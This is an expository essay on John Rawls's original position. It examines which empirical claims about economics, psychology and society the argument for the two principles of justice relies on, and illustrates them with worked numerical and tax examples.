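# What Rawls's original position assumes about how societies work

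## What is the original position, and what are the parties allowed to know?

The original position is an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing who they are in it. It is the central device of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). The parties know nothing particular about themselves, but they know a good deal about economics, psychology and politics, which they need in order to choose.

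Rawls starts from the fact that people can all live better by cooperating than any of them could alone. They share an interest in cooperating, but each prefers a larger share of the proceeds to a smaller one, so they need principles for assigning rights and duties and for dividing what they produce. In 1971 the dominant systematic theory was utilitarianism, the view that institutions are just when they bring about the greatest satisfaction, added up (or, in a later version, averaged) over everyone. Rawls objected that a sum of satisfactions doesn't show who gains and who loses. In principle, a large enough benefit to the many could justify taking away the freedom of a few, though in practice the benefit would rarely be large enough. According to the interpretation in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he also thought that utilitarianism would keep coming back,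 however often philosophers refuted it, until someone offered an equally systematic alternative.

Rawls wanted principles for what he called the basic structure, which is a society's main political, economic and family institutions taken together as one system. His examples include the legal protection of free thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He chose the basic structure because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone has done anything to deserve a better or worse start. The principles need not suit clubs or other private associations. To simplify the problem further, he assumed that the society has no dealings with other societies and, for the most part, that everybody complies with whatever rules are just.

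### The choice

Rawls took his method from the social contract tradition, in which philosophers test political arrangements by asking whether people would agree to them. The difficulty is that what people will agree to depends on what they know about their own bargaining strength. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* the example is John Locke, whose contractors know their own sex, property and social standing. Men of property can then hold out for terms that suit them, and women and poorer men may find it rational to give up an equal political voice in exchange for the benefits of political society. Rawls's own example is about tax. Someone who knows he is rich has reason to propose that welfare taxes are unjust, and someone who knows he is poor has reason to propose the opposite. (In Edmonds's version, investment bankers and social workers disagree about the fair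 rate.)

Rawls put the choosers, whom he called the parties, behind a veil of ignorance, a rule that they may not use facts about who they are or which society they live in. The parties are rational in roughly the economist's sense: they have consistent preferences and take effective means to their ends. They neither care how well the others do nor envy them. Rawls did not mean this as a description of human beings. A party who might turn out to occupy any position in society has to protect the interests of people in every position, so ignorance combined with indifference has much the same effect as benevolence. Rawls thought this combination also gave clearer answers, because nobody has to decide how much benevolence to assume.

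The veil of ignorance prevents bargaining because no party knows which terms would benefit them. Since the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, whatever persuades one persuades them all, so the reasoning of one party picked at random can stand in for a unanimous agreement. The original position is a thought experiment, and a reader can enter it at any time by arguing only from the permitted information. The parties compare principles on a short list that Rawls drew from the history of moral philosophy, rather than inventing their own. The list includes versions of utilitarianism and Rawls's own proposal.

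The parties do not know their own aims, but Rawls holds that they can still prefer some options to others because they want primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect (the features of institutions that give people confidence in their own worth and in that of their plans). These goods are useful for almost any aim, so the parties try to secure as much of them as they can. In 1971 Rawls presented them as things that any rational person wants. Critics described lives in which one or another of them is useless, and in the preface to the later edition Rawls conceded that he had left it unclear whether the list rested on human psychology alone or also on a moral ideal of the person. He chose to rest it on the ideal, defining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. This revision reduces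 one of the theory's factual assumptions but does not remove it, because what citizens need is still partly a question of fact.

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. In their final form they come to this:

1. Each person has an equal right to the fullest system of basic liberties that everyone can have together.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) do the most possible for the least advantaged, consistent with fair saving for later generations, and (b) attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

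The basic liberties are a definite list that includes the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, freedom of the person and the right to hold personal property. The list excludes the right to own means of production and unrestricted freedom of contract. Part (a) of the second principle is the difference principle. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can adopt one of three sets of economic rules. Under the first, both groups receive 10. Under the second, the worse-off group receives 14 and the better-off group 30. Under the third, they receive 13 and 60. The difference principle selects the second, although the third yields by far the largest total and only the first yields equality. The least advantaged are the group with the smallest share of primary goods. For practical purposes, Rawls suggested counting as least advantaged everyone with about the income and wealth of an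 unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median.

The principles come in a strict order. A society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains, however large, and may restrict a liberty only to protect liberty. Fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle, and both come before efficiency and maximizing the total of advantages. Rawls called this ordering an approximation and expected it to fail in some circumstances.

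### What the veil hides and what it lets through

The parties' ignorance goes well beyond their own names and bank balances. Rawls hides from them:

- their class, wealth, sex, race, intelligence and other talents
- their religion, their aims in life, and traits of temperament such as a dislike of risk
- the generation they belong to
- their society's wealth, natural resources, political situation and level of culture
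- the course of history, including which kinds of society exist and how often each has occurred

These are particular facts. Rawls does let the parties know general facts, meaning the laws and generalisations of economics, psychology and social science. They "understand political affairs and the principles of economic theory" (1999 edition, p. 119), and they know how societies are organised and how human psychology works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples ranging from the theory of supply and demand to evolutionary biology, provided the science is relatively uncontroversial. The parties also know that resources in their society are scarce, but not desperately so, and that people's aims conflict. Rawls, following David Hume, called these conditions the circumstances of justice. *Facts, general (in OP argument and as part of justification)* (Mandle and Reidy 2014) adds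 that the parties know citizens hold a variety of religious, philosophical and political doctrines.

Rawls let the parties know general facts because principles have to suit the kind of cooperation they regulate. His main example is psychological. If people who grew up under institutions that fully satisfied certain principles would never come to want to follow them, their society would have trouble holding together, and the parties should count this against the principles. Rawls called a conception of justice stable when living under it tends to produce the motives that sustain it. A duty to care about billions of strangers as much as about one's own children would presumably fail this test. The parties must also ask whether they could keep to their agreement once they learned their place in society, a difficulty Rawls called the strains of commitment. They need some knowledge of psychology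 to answer either question.

Rawls hid particular facts from the parties mainly to prevent bias. He extended this reasoning from individuals to generations, because parties who knew when they lived could choose rules for saving and natural resources that favoured their own time. The veil does not fully prevent this. The parties know that they are contemporaries, so they could all agree to save nothing for their successors, and Rawls had to add a further assumption to rule this out. His second reason for the veil was that there would be hardly any theory without it, since people with full information would agree unanimously on only a few obvious cases.

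Because the parties are not allowed to know history, they have the results of social science without the record of cases an economist would use to check those results. Whoever sets up the thought experiment has to check the results for them.

### Thick and thin veils

The economist John Harsanyi modeled impartiality by hiding information before Rawls did, in a utilitarian theory published in the 1950s. Harsanyi's chooser may know everything about the society, including what each member wants, except which member he is, and he assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If *n* people have well-being levels *u*₁, *u*₂, … *u*ₙ under some set of institutions, his expected well-being is the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. A chooser who wants the best expectation therefore picks the institutions with the highest average utility, so impartiality in this model leads to utilitarianism.

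Philosophers call Harsanyi's veil thin and Rawls's thick. The main argument for the thick veil is that the institutions being judged partly shape people's desires. In a segregated society, many citizens will have racist preferences, and a chooser who gives equal consideration to every existing preference will count those too. Rawls's parties don't know anyone's actual preferences, so they can assess the institutions without relying on attitudes that the institutions helped create.

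A committed utilitarian need not accept this. In *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, von Platz (2017) argues that people who disagree about how thick the veil should be already disagree about what justice is, so the veil cannot serve as an independent argument against utilitarianism. That seems right for the veil on its own. He also points out that a philosopher who believes justice does not depend on human psychology should want a thicker veil than Rawls's, one that hides human psychology too.

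The choice of veil also affects how much the decision depends on the general facts. Harsanyi's chooser can consult the particulars of the society he is considering, so he could notice that some economic law does not hold there, while Rawls's parties could not.

### From principles to cases

Rawls described a four-stage sequence in which the veil of ignorance gradually lifts as people apply the principles to actual institutions.

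| Stage | What people settle | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | The principles of justice | General facts and the circumstances of justice |
| Constitutional convention | The constitution, guided mainly by the first principle | In addition, their own society's resources, economic level and political culture |
| Legislature | Laws and economic policy, guided mainly by the second principle | The full range of economic and social facts, but still nothing about themselves |
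| Judges, officials and citizens | Particular cases | Everything |

At each stage Rawls lets people learn what they need to apply the principles intelligently, but withholds whatever would still tempt them to favour themselves. His description of the sequence can mislead because he uses "general facts about society" for such things as one society's size and wealth. These are particular facts in the sense used above, and the parties in the original position do not know them, though they know the laws of social science from the start.

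Rawls expected reasonable people at the legislative stage to disagree about whether a given tax or labour law satisfies the difference principle, because the answer often depends on "speculative political and economic doctrines". Often the most anyone can say of a law is that it is not clearly unjust, and if a just constitution allows several such policies, the legislature may enact any of them. Violations of the basic liberties are usually much easier to see. Rawls's concession about economics is sensible, but it is slightly at odds with the first stage, where the parties also use economics to choose the difference principle and Rawls treats the economics as something they simply know. They may need only its broader, less disputed parts, depending on which economic claims the argument uses.

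None of this explains why anyone should accept Rawls's description of the choice over Harsanyi's. Rawls openly said that he shaped the original position to "get the desired solution", which sounds like cheating, and he defended this with the idea of reflective equilibrium. People start with some judgements they are sure of, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and others they hold less firmly, such as how wealth should be distributed. They compare these with the principles that a plausible version of the original position yields. Where the two conflict, they revise either the set-up or the judgement, and they continue until their principles and considered judgements agree. This agreement is reflective equilibrium, and new arguments or cases can always upset it.

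That procedure tests the principles against moral convictions, but it is not designed to test the economics and psychology that the parties rely on, which also affect the outcome. Rawls remarked that a problem of rational choice has a definite answer only once we know what the choosers believe. The parties have a reason to permit inequality if they believe that higher pay for some draws out effort that benefits everyone, but a reason to fear it if they believe that higher pay mostly buys political power. The veil prevents bias in their own favor but not mistakes about society, so their choice can be only as good as the social knowledge that the theorist gives them. Assessing the argument therefore requires identifying the claims about society it needs and checking whether they are true.

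## Which claims about society does the argument for the two principles need?

Rawls gave several arguments for the two principles rather than a single proof. He called the reasoning informal and left the parties to judge where the balance of reasons lies. The arguments rest on different claims about society, so some of those claims could be false without weakening the overall case much. How much a claim matters also depends on which alternative the parties are considering. Several claims that count heavily against utilitarianism count much less against a mixed view that guarantees everyone's liberties and a minimum income.

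### The maximin argument

The best-known argument uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. In the earlier example, two equal groups could receive 10 and 10, 14 and 30, or 13 and 60. Someone following the maximin rule would choose 14 and 30, as would someone following the difference principle. Rawls remarks that a person would choose the two principles for a society in which his enemy would assign him his place.

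As a general rule maximin is bad advice, and Rawls agrees. Given a choice between a ticket that pays either nothing or a million dollars and a ticket that pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar, a follower of maximin takes the one-dollar ticket. Rawls thought the rule made sense only in unusual situations, which have three features:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
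- The chooser cares very little about anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The lack of probabilities comes mainly from the veil of ignorance, which is part of the set-up, but the argument for the two principles also needs the factual claim that social advantages persist. That claim seems safe. Rawls considers an argument, adapted from the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, that self-interested people would accept utility as the test of public policy because each person's gains and losses would even out over many decisions. If this were true, the parties would have objective grounds for assuming equal chances. Rawls replies that it could only be true of a very odd society, in which political decisions were small and more or less independent of one another, and people moved between social positions at random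 for long enough to average out their luck (or some other mechanism spread the benefits of legislation evenly over time). His counterexample is a country that drops its tariffs on imported food. Industrial workers eat more cheaply, landowners lose, and the change in their relative positions may be permanent.

The guaranteed minimum, however, depends on how a society governed by the two principles would turn out. Rawls says that the principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum if they are workable and compatible with reasonable demands of efficiency. Strictly, the difference principle guarantees only the best feasible minimum, which could still be miserable in an unproductive economy. A party who expected that would have a lot to gain above the minimum and some reason to gamble. Rawls partly addresses this by having the parties assume that their society can make the basic liberties effective,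 or can at least work towards doing so. For societies that cannot yet do this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general rule that Rawls kept in reserve, which distributes all primary goods equally, including liberties, unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favoured.

Rawls also claims that once people have met their basic material needs, they care more about running their own lives than about further wealth, an idea he credits to John Stuart Mill. If this is right, the parties will refuse to risk their liberties for a higher income, and Rawls calls the maximin argument practically decisive at that point. But if many people would happily give up a political right for a large enough rise in income, the strict priority of liberty loses much of its support.

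The claim about intolerable outcomes concerns how societies would turn out under alternatives to the two principles. Rawls says that he need not settle whether maximising utility would ever justify slavery or serfdom. Utilitarians usually answer that, given the facts about human nature and society, oppression is a poor way to produce happiness. Rawls replies that these facts may be only probable, or even doubtful, and that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than rely on them. The parties need only believe that they can't rule out serfdom in a utilitarian society, not that such societies generally end in it. This premise is hard to refute, because doing so would take a well-established law that maximising utility always protects the basic liberties. Even then, Rawls thinks citizens gain something by telling one another publicly that they do not wish things had been different.

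Rawls accepts favourable factual assumptions more readily when his own argument needs them. One objection to the difference principle is that it makes a billion-dollar gain for the rich just or unjust depending on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. Rawls answers that such cases cannot arise in practice. He expects that in a competitive economy with open careers, higher pay will mostly cover the costs of training and the needs of organisations, and a growing supply of educated people will narrow the differences in pay. He would not accept this kind of answer from a utilitarian. He could say that less is at stake in his case, because his mistake would only produce very large inequalities, while a utilitarian who gets the facts wrong may deprive people of their freedom. But very large inequalities may also threaten political freedom, so this defence works only if a society can stop wealth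 from influencing politics.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. He held that anyone with no evidence about their position should assume equal chances, as his own chooser does. If the figures above measure utility, the three sets of rules have expected values of 10, 22 and 36.5, so Harsanyi's chooser chooses the rules that yield 13 and 60. Passing up a half chance of gaining 30 units to avoid a half chance of losing one looks excessively cautious.

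Rawls makes two main replies. First, he argues that equal chances with no evidence behind them are only "as-if probabilities". A serious decision needs a basis in known facts, especially if the parties must be able to defend it to their descendants, and assuming equal chances without that basis is just an indirect way of assuming the utility principle. Second, he objects that Harsanyi's chooser adds up the value of being a devout believer, by the believer's standards, and the value of being a committed atheist, by the atheist's, as if he had no commitments of his own. Rawls's parties know that they have definite aims, though not what those aims are, and they want to protect them.

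Harsanyi's followers often say that Rawls has quietly assumed a dislike of risk. Rawls denies this because the parties do not know how they feel about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their choice to buying insurance, which people do without being timid in general. Even someone who loves gambling might be born into a repressive society that never let them gamble. The encyclopedia also notes that Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the decent minimum his principles secure and the intolerable outcomes the alternatives might allow. That seems an improvement, but it makes the argument depend more on predictions about societies. Few people would accept an equal chance of every position under utilitarianism if the worst were serfdom, but Harsanyi's calculation looks reasonable if the worst is an ordinary job with somewhat lower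 pay. Rawls conceded that a sufficiently cautious version of average utility would come close to the difference principle in economic matters.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a position in between. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains her method. The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible gain above it, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², one of Buchak's examples of a cautious attitude, an even chance gets a weight of only 0.25, and the two unequal sets of rules score as follows:

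- 14 and 30: 14 + 0.25 × 16 = 18
- 13 and 60: 13 + 0.25 × 47 = 24.75

This chooser still sides with Harsanyi. To side with Rawls here, a chooser would have to give an even chance a weight below 1/31. Someone who gives no weight to any chance short of certainty is following maximin. Buchak holds that people who choose for others should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the parties do this, they adopt a principle that counts everybody's interests but gives more weight to those of the worse off.

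Weithman objects that Buchak still assumes an equal chance of being each person. The parties could convert this into chances of occupying each social class only if they knew how many people each class would contain under every principle on the list, and he doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles. Buchak has replied that, if the information were available, the parties could use it and remain impartial. Weithman answers that fundamental principles of justice must express moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that these ideals exclude the information. His doubt seems well founded even without this appeal to moral ideals, because the size of a class depends on technology, resources and history as well as on economic laws, and of these Rawls's parties know only the laws.

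H. Orri Stefánsson changes another assumption in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) by letting the parties dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. He finds that they would then choose a form of egalitarianism that differs in structure from the principles of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak.

### What maximin leaves open

The parties could also adopt what Rawls calls restricted utility, which guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and beyond that maximises average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later said that maximin alone cannot justify the difference principle against this rival. Even the worst-off in such a society would have a life they could accept, so the parties would have no grave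 risk to avoid. The maximin argument therefore supports the basic liberties and fair opportunity, but the difference principle needs other support.

Rawls relies mainly on reciprocity. The difference principle does not let the better off gain at the expense of the worst off, whereas restricted utility does once everyone has the minimum. The parties are not moved by fairness as such, so reciprocity matters to them only through its effects on people, which Rawls has to predict. He expects that a welfare state with a minimum income but no limit on inequality may develop a "discouraged and depressed underclass" that depends on benefits and takes no part in public life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the poorest citizens in existing welfare states participate little in politics. This fits the prediction, but it can't show that the difference principle would do better, because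 no society run on that principle exists for comparison.

Other philosophers doubt that the parties would choose the difference principle. Johan Gustafsson has built models of the choice in which they would not. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, a reply in *The Journal of Philosophy*, objects that his models beg the question by assuming that the standards of rationality for one person also apply to collective choices.

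### Incentives and the spread of gains

Rawls suggests that entrepreneurs' better prospects could benefit unskilled workers by encouraging entrepreneurs to run the economy more efficiently and innovate faster. He declines to consider "how far these things are true" and says only that a defender of such inequalities must argue something of the kind.

He can do this because the difference principle is conditional. If higher pay does not lead to more effort or skill, and serves no other purpose, the principle requires legislators to abolish it. The parties need only the much weaker belief that some inequalities could help the worst off. If they believed that none ever could, the difference principle and strict equality would require the same institutions, and it would hardly matter which they chose. Rawls describes a similar case, a peasant society whose members believe that the stock of wealth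 is fixed, so that one person's gain is another's loss. If they were right, he says, justice would require equal shares.

Rawls also often writes as if everyone benefits when inequalities help the worst off. With more than two groups, this requires a further condition, which he calls chain connection. It holds when every change that raises the prospects of the lowest group also raises the prospects of all groups between the lowest and the highest. In the invented figures below, three groups of equal size choose among several sets of economic rules.

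| Case | Rules | Unskilled workers | Semi-skilled workers | Entrepreneurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain connection holds | A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| | B | 12 | 15 | 20 | 47 |
| | C | 14 | 20 | 32 | 66 |
| | D | 13 | 22 | 45 | 80 |
| Chain connection fails | E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| | F | 12 | 20 | 25 | 57 |
| | G | 14 | 15 | 27 | 56 |

Where chain connection holds, every group gains as the society moves from A to B and from B to C. The difference principle selects C. Maximizing average utility requires the same steps up to C, and then a further step to D, where the unskilled workers lose. Chain connection covers only changes that help the lowest group, so it implies nothing about that last step.

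Chain connection fails in the move from F to G, which raises the unskilled workers from 12 to 14 but lowers the semi-skilled workers from 20 to 15. This might happen if new machines let unskilled people do semi-skilled work. The difference principle selects G, although the total is lower. Rawls accepts this result because he thinks better-off groups should not be able to veto benefits for the least favoured.

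His other condition is close-knitness, which means that no group's prospects can change without changing the prospects of every other group. It fails if, for instance, the society could raise the entrepreneurs from 32 to 40 under rules C and leave everyone else where they were. The simple difference principle gives no reason to prefer either outcome. For such cases Rawls has the lexical difference principle, which first maximises the position of the worst-off group, then that of the second worst-off, and so on up. Under this version, the change is an improvement. He doubts that anyone will need it, because when the rich stand to gain a lot, there should be some way to pass part of the gain to those who are worse off.

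Rawls did not examine how often either condition holds, and said that the difference principle does not depend on them. He is right about what the principle requires, but the case for choosing it is weaker without chain connection. One of his arguments is that people support institutions under which everybody benefits, and the semi-skilled workers who would drop from 20 to 15 may not feel like beneficiaries. A defender can reply that they still have more than the 10 they would get under equality, but so does everyone under rules D, which the difference principle rejects. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that Rawls's later case from reciprocity relies on an unjustifiable sequencing of the unequal divisions that benefit everyone compared with equality. He thinks the natural way to fix this leads to restricted utility.

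### Keeping the agreement

The argument from the strains of commitment depends on a difference between gambling and agreeing. A gambler can take a chance while planning to back out if he loses, but someone who makes an agreement in good faith must have reason to believe that he will keep it even if things go as badly as they could. The agreement in the original position is also permanent. Rawls claims that people cannot be confident of keeping to principles that might take away their freedom for life so that others can have more. He admits that any principle may demand large sacrifices from somebody, including people who benefited from earlier injustice, but he argues that the strains are worse under utilitarianism and that the parties have an alternative that avoids the worst of them.

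Utilitarians can reply that this underrates education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the argument that people have restrained their own interests for centuries for the sake of religious beliefs, and could learn to do the same for the general welfare. The example is fair, but many believers presumably thought their sacrifices were good for them too, and a utilitarian cannot tell the person who loses out the same thing. If the reply succeeds, this argument against utilitarianism fails. The argument was never very strong against restricted utility, because the guaranteed minimum already removes the outcomes people would find hardest to bear.

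Rawls's account of stability concerns whether just institutions can last. Even under such institutions, an individual can often do better by cheating while everybody else complies, so they will last only if most people want to act justly. Rawls thinks this desire grows out of three tendencies. Children come to love parents who evidently care for them. People become friendly and trusting towards associates who do their part in arrangements that everyone knows to be fair. When people see that they and those they care about benefit from just institutions, they come to want to uphold those institutions. All three tendencies depend on a readiness to answer in kind, which Rawls calls "a deep psychological fact".

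Rawls supports the claim by arguing that a community whose members answered love with hate would soon fall apart, and that creatures with such a psychology would have died out in the course of evolution. This makes some tendency to reciprocate very likely, but he needs a stronger claim, that his principles would produce more loyalty than rival principles would. He argues that utilitarian institutions give the less advantaged little to reciprocate. If the better off justify their position by saying that it raises total utility, Rawls finds it hard to see why this should make anyone with less feel friendly towards them, and thinks it might arouse suspicion instead. A utilitarian society would therefore have to rely on sympathy, which he considers a weaker motive. If sympathy, habit or national feeling can hold a society together about as well as reciprocity can, stability gives the parties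 no reason to prefer the two principles.

### Self-respect and envy

Rawls thinks that people's confidence in their own worth depends partly on how their society publicly treats them, and that the least advantaged would find it harder to keep that confidence under utilitarianism. A utilitarian can answer that the calculation of average utility already includes any loss of self-respect. Rawls replies that principles of justice must be public, so if average utility would be higher in a society whose citizens believed in the two principles, the parties should choose those principles, and it would be a mistake to call the result utilitarian.

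Rawls also has to assume that equal citizenship can satisfy people's need for status. Everyone can have the same vote and legal rights, but not everyone can have an above-average income, so if people took their status mainly from income, nobody could gain status without someone else losing it. Equal liberties would then do less to support self-respect. Constant competition for relative position might also make people willing to trade liberty for economic growth. Rawls admits that income probably affects self-respect to some extent. He would then include self-respect in the index of primary goods, so that an inequality that humiliates the worst off lowers their measured position. The difference principle would still apply, but it would allow smaller inequalities, and the index would be much harder to calculate.

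The parties feel no envy, although the people who will live under the principles do. Rawls therefore first derives the principles as though envy did not exist, then asks whether a society that followed them would produce enough envy to undermine them. He defines envy as hostility towards the greater advantages of others, strong enough that a person would give something up to reduce those advantages. He calls it excusable when the gap is so large that nobody could reasonably expect the person to feel otherwise.

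Rawls expects little excusable envy in his just society because he thinks equal citizenship supports people's confidence, the inequalities are moderate, the better off do not flaunt what they have, and people compare themselves mostly with others in their own associations. This last expectation looks the least secure, because it depends on how much people see of lives unlike their own. If Rawls is wrong about envy overall, he says the parties must reconsider their choice. This is one of the few places where he names a psychological finding that could overturn the principles.

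### Wealth and political power

Rawls wants the equal political liberties to have what he calls fair value, so that equally able and motivated citizens have about the same chance of influencing politics whatever their class. Since the difference principle permits unequal wealth, institutions must be able to stop the rich from turning it into political influence. Rawls suggests spreading property ownership widely, paying for political parties out of taxes and subsidising public discussion.

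Rawls says that constitutional governments have generally failed to secure the fair value of political liberty and never seem to have seriously tried, and he leaves the causes to political sociology. His argument therefore assumes that measures to secure that fair value would work if a society adopted them. If they would not, legislators must reduce inequality below the level that the difference principle alone would allow, because liberty comes first. Rawls anticipates this in his explanation of chain connection, where he caps the gains of the most favoured group to prevent unjust effects on politics. The cap might have to be very low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites William Edmundson's argument that an economy with private ownership of the means of production cannot sustain the fair value of political liberty, which would rule out one of the two economic systems that Rawls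 thought just.

### Choosing the principles and applying them

One can tell whether a premise is needed to choose the principles or only to apply them by asking what would change if it were false. If incentives did not work, parties who had chosen the difference principle could keep it, and legislators would narrow pay differences. If people could accept large lifelong sacrifices for strangers without resentment, the parties would lose a reason to choose the two principles over utilitarianism. A few premises matter for both choice and application, such as how envious people are. Moderate envy only changes how much inequality the difference principle permits, but severe envy is a reason to choose another principle.

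Rawls says that, other things equal, the parties should prefer a conception of justice that rests on markedly simpler general facts, and he thinks this favours the two principles over utility. This seems right for the basic liberties, since the parties need to believe little more than that oppression is possible and hard to bear. It is less clear for the difference principle, because to prefer it to restricted utility, the parties have to predict how two fairly similar economic systems would affect the self-respect and loyalty of their poorest members, which is hard even for people who can look at the evidence.

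| Premise | Role in the argument | If it is false | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social advantages persist | Denies the parties objective grounds for assuming equal chances | Edgeworth's argument for average utility revives | Choosing |
| The two principles secure a decent minimum | Makes it pointless to gamble for more | The parties have a reason to gamble | Choosing |
| Utilitarian institutions might oppress some people | Makes average utility too dangerous to choose | The maximin argument against utilitarianism fails | Choosing |
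| People whose basic needs are met put liberty before further wealth | Supports the priority of liberty | The parties may want to allow some trade-offs | Choosing |
| Inequalities stay moderate in an open, competitive economy | Answers the objection about billions and pennies | The difference principle permits extreme gaps for tiny gains | Choosing |
| People cannot reliably keep to principles that sacrifice them for others | Counts against utilitarianism | The argument from strains of commitment fails | Choosing |
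| People answer fair treatment with loyalty, more than sympathy alone would produce | Makes the two principles more stable than utilitarianism | Stability favours neither side | Choosing |
| Unlimited inequality above a minimum demoralises the worst off | Supports the difference principle over restricted utility | Restricted utility is about as good a choice | Choosing |
| Chain connection | Means that changes which help the worst off also help the groups in between | Middle groups can lose, and the appeal to everyone's benefit weakens | Supports choosing, but not essential |
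| Close-knitness | Permits the simple wording of the difference principle | Rawls needs the lexical version | Wording only |
| Equal citizenship meets the need for status, and excusable envy stays low | Shows that people can live with the inequalities | Permitted inequalities shrink, or the parties reconsider | Both |
| Higher rewards lead people to produce more, to the benefit of the worst off | Justifies particular inequalities | The difference principle requires much more equality | Applying |
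| Institutions can keep wealth from buying political power | Makes unequal wealth compatible with equal political liberty | Liberty requires tighter limits on wealth or different ownership | Applying |

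## How far does the answer change when the economics changes?

Rawls claimed that unequal pay can leave even the worst-paid better off. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he illustrated this claim with a graph of the shares that two groups can reach under different economic rules. Different assumptions about the economy change the shape of the graph. Some only alter the tax rate that best satisfies the difference principle, while others would give the parties a reason to choose a different principle.

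### The production curve

The horizontal axis of the graph shows the share of the more advantaged group and the vertical axis that of the less advantaged, both measured as expected lifetime income and wealth. The curve starts at the origin, O, where both groups receive the same pay. Both groups gain as pay differences begin to widen, so the curve rises to a peak at D, the best point for the less advantaged. It then slopes down through B (for the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham), where the average is highest, to F, the "feudal" point, where the more advantaged get the most they can. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 10 and 10 would be O, 14 and 30 would be D, and 13 and 60 would be B.

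The curve rises at first because of an assumption about incentives. Rawls writes that higher pay covers the cost of training, draws people into responsible positions and encourages effort. Otsuka reads each point on the curve as a tax rate. At O the government taxes away all differences in earnings, so people have little reason to acquire or use valuable skills, and there is little to share. As the rate falls, people earn more, and for a while the less advantaged gain even though the government takes a smaller fraction. Past D, with each further cut they lose more in transfers than they gain from the extra production.

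Each curve describes one way of organising production, and only pay varies along it. Other institutions might have a higher curve, and the difference principle requires the highest point on the best curve available. To apply the principle, legislators therefore need to know how people would respond to tax rates and institutions their society has never tried.

The curve might fall very slowly after D, as in the move from 14 and 30 to 13 and 60. Rawls replies, as before, that society could pass on part of so large a gain. If the government could transfer 2 from the better off without loss, the result would be 15 and 58. Both groups would do better than at 14 and 30, so D was never the peak. This is a good reply if little is lost in the transfer, but it is weaker if the better off earn 60 only because nobody taxes them.

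Rawls expected competition to limit pay differences, but he considered how it might fail if doctors pushed up their incomes by restricting entry to their profession. He thought society should then find out why competition had failed and correct the problem, if it could do so without violating the basic liberties or fair opportunity. He added in a footnote that we might also have to reconsider whether the difference principle is sound. So he accepted that facts about labour markets could count against the principle.

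The curve also helps show why Otsuka objects to Rawls's sequencing. Rawls imagines the parties moving from O to D, since everyone gains, and stopping there because beyond D one group gains only at the other's expense. But the points stand for tax rates, and nothing requires the parties to consider high rates before low ones. If they compared B with O first, they would find that B is also better for everyone (13 and 60 against 10 and 10), and moving from B to D would then be at the expense of the better off.

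Rawls's defence of the inequality at D also assumes that the available institutions form a rough continuum. Derek Parfit gives an example in which India in 1800 can have one of three constitutions, under which the Indians and the British receive 100 and 100, 120 and 110, or 115 and 140. The difference principle selects the third, because its lowest share is higher than the lowest share under either of the others. Yet the Indians, who are worst off under the third constitution, would have had 120 under the second. Rawls found the example unrealistic and answered that there would be other constitutions very similar to the selected one, and that among these, making the British worse off would not help the Indians. If a society could choose only between a few very different systems, he could not offer the worst off this justification, although the difference principle would still select the same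 system.

### A tax example

Some arithmetic shows how far D can move. Suppose that the least advantaged earn nothing. The government taxes all income at a flat rate *t* and pays out the revenue as an equal grant to everyone, which serves as an income floor. Average taxable income is 100 × (1 − *t*)^*e*, so it would be 100 without the tax. The exponent *e*, called the elasticity of taxable income, measures how strongly people respond: if the share of their income that they keep rises by 1%, taxable income rises by about *e*%. The floor is then

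100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)^*e*

A higher rate takes a larger share of a smaller total. The two effects balance when 1 − *t* = *et*, so the floor is highest at *t* = 1/(1 + *e*).

| Elasticity *e* | Rate that maximises the floor | Floor | Best rate for the least advantaged if they also earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 53 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 38 | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 33% |

In the last column, the least advantaged earn a quarter of the average income and respond to tax as everyone else does. The tax rate that maximizes their disposable income is lower because they pay some of the tax themselves.

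The same example produces a complete production curve. Let half the population earn and the other half not, and let *e* be 0.5:

| Rule | Tax rate | Non-earners | Earners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference principle | 67% | 38 | 77 | 58 |
| Utilitarianism, if well-being is the logarithm of income | 42% | 32 | 120 | 76 |
| Highest average income with a floor of 25 | 30% | 25 | 143 | 84 |
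| Highest average income | 0% | 0 | 200 | 100 |

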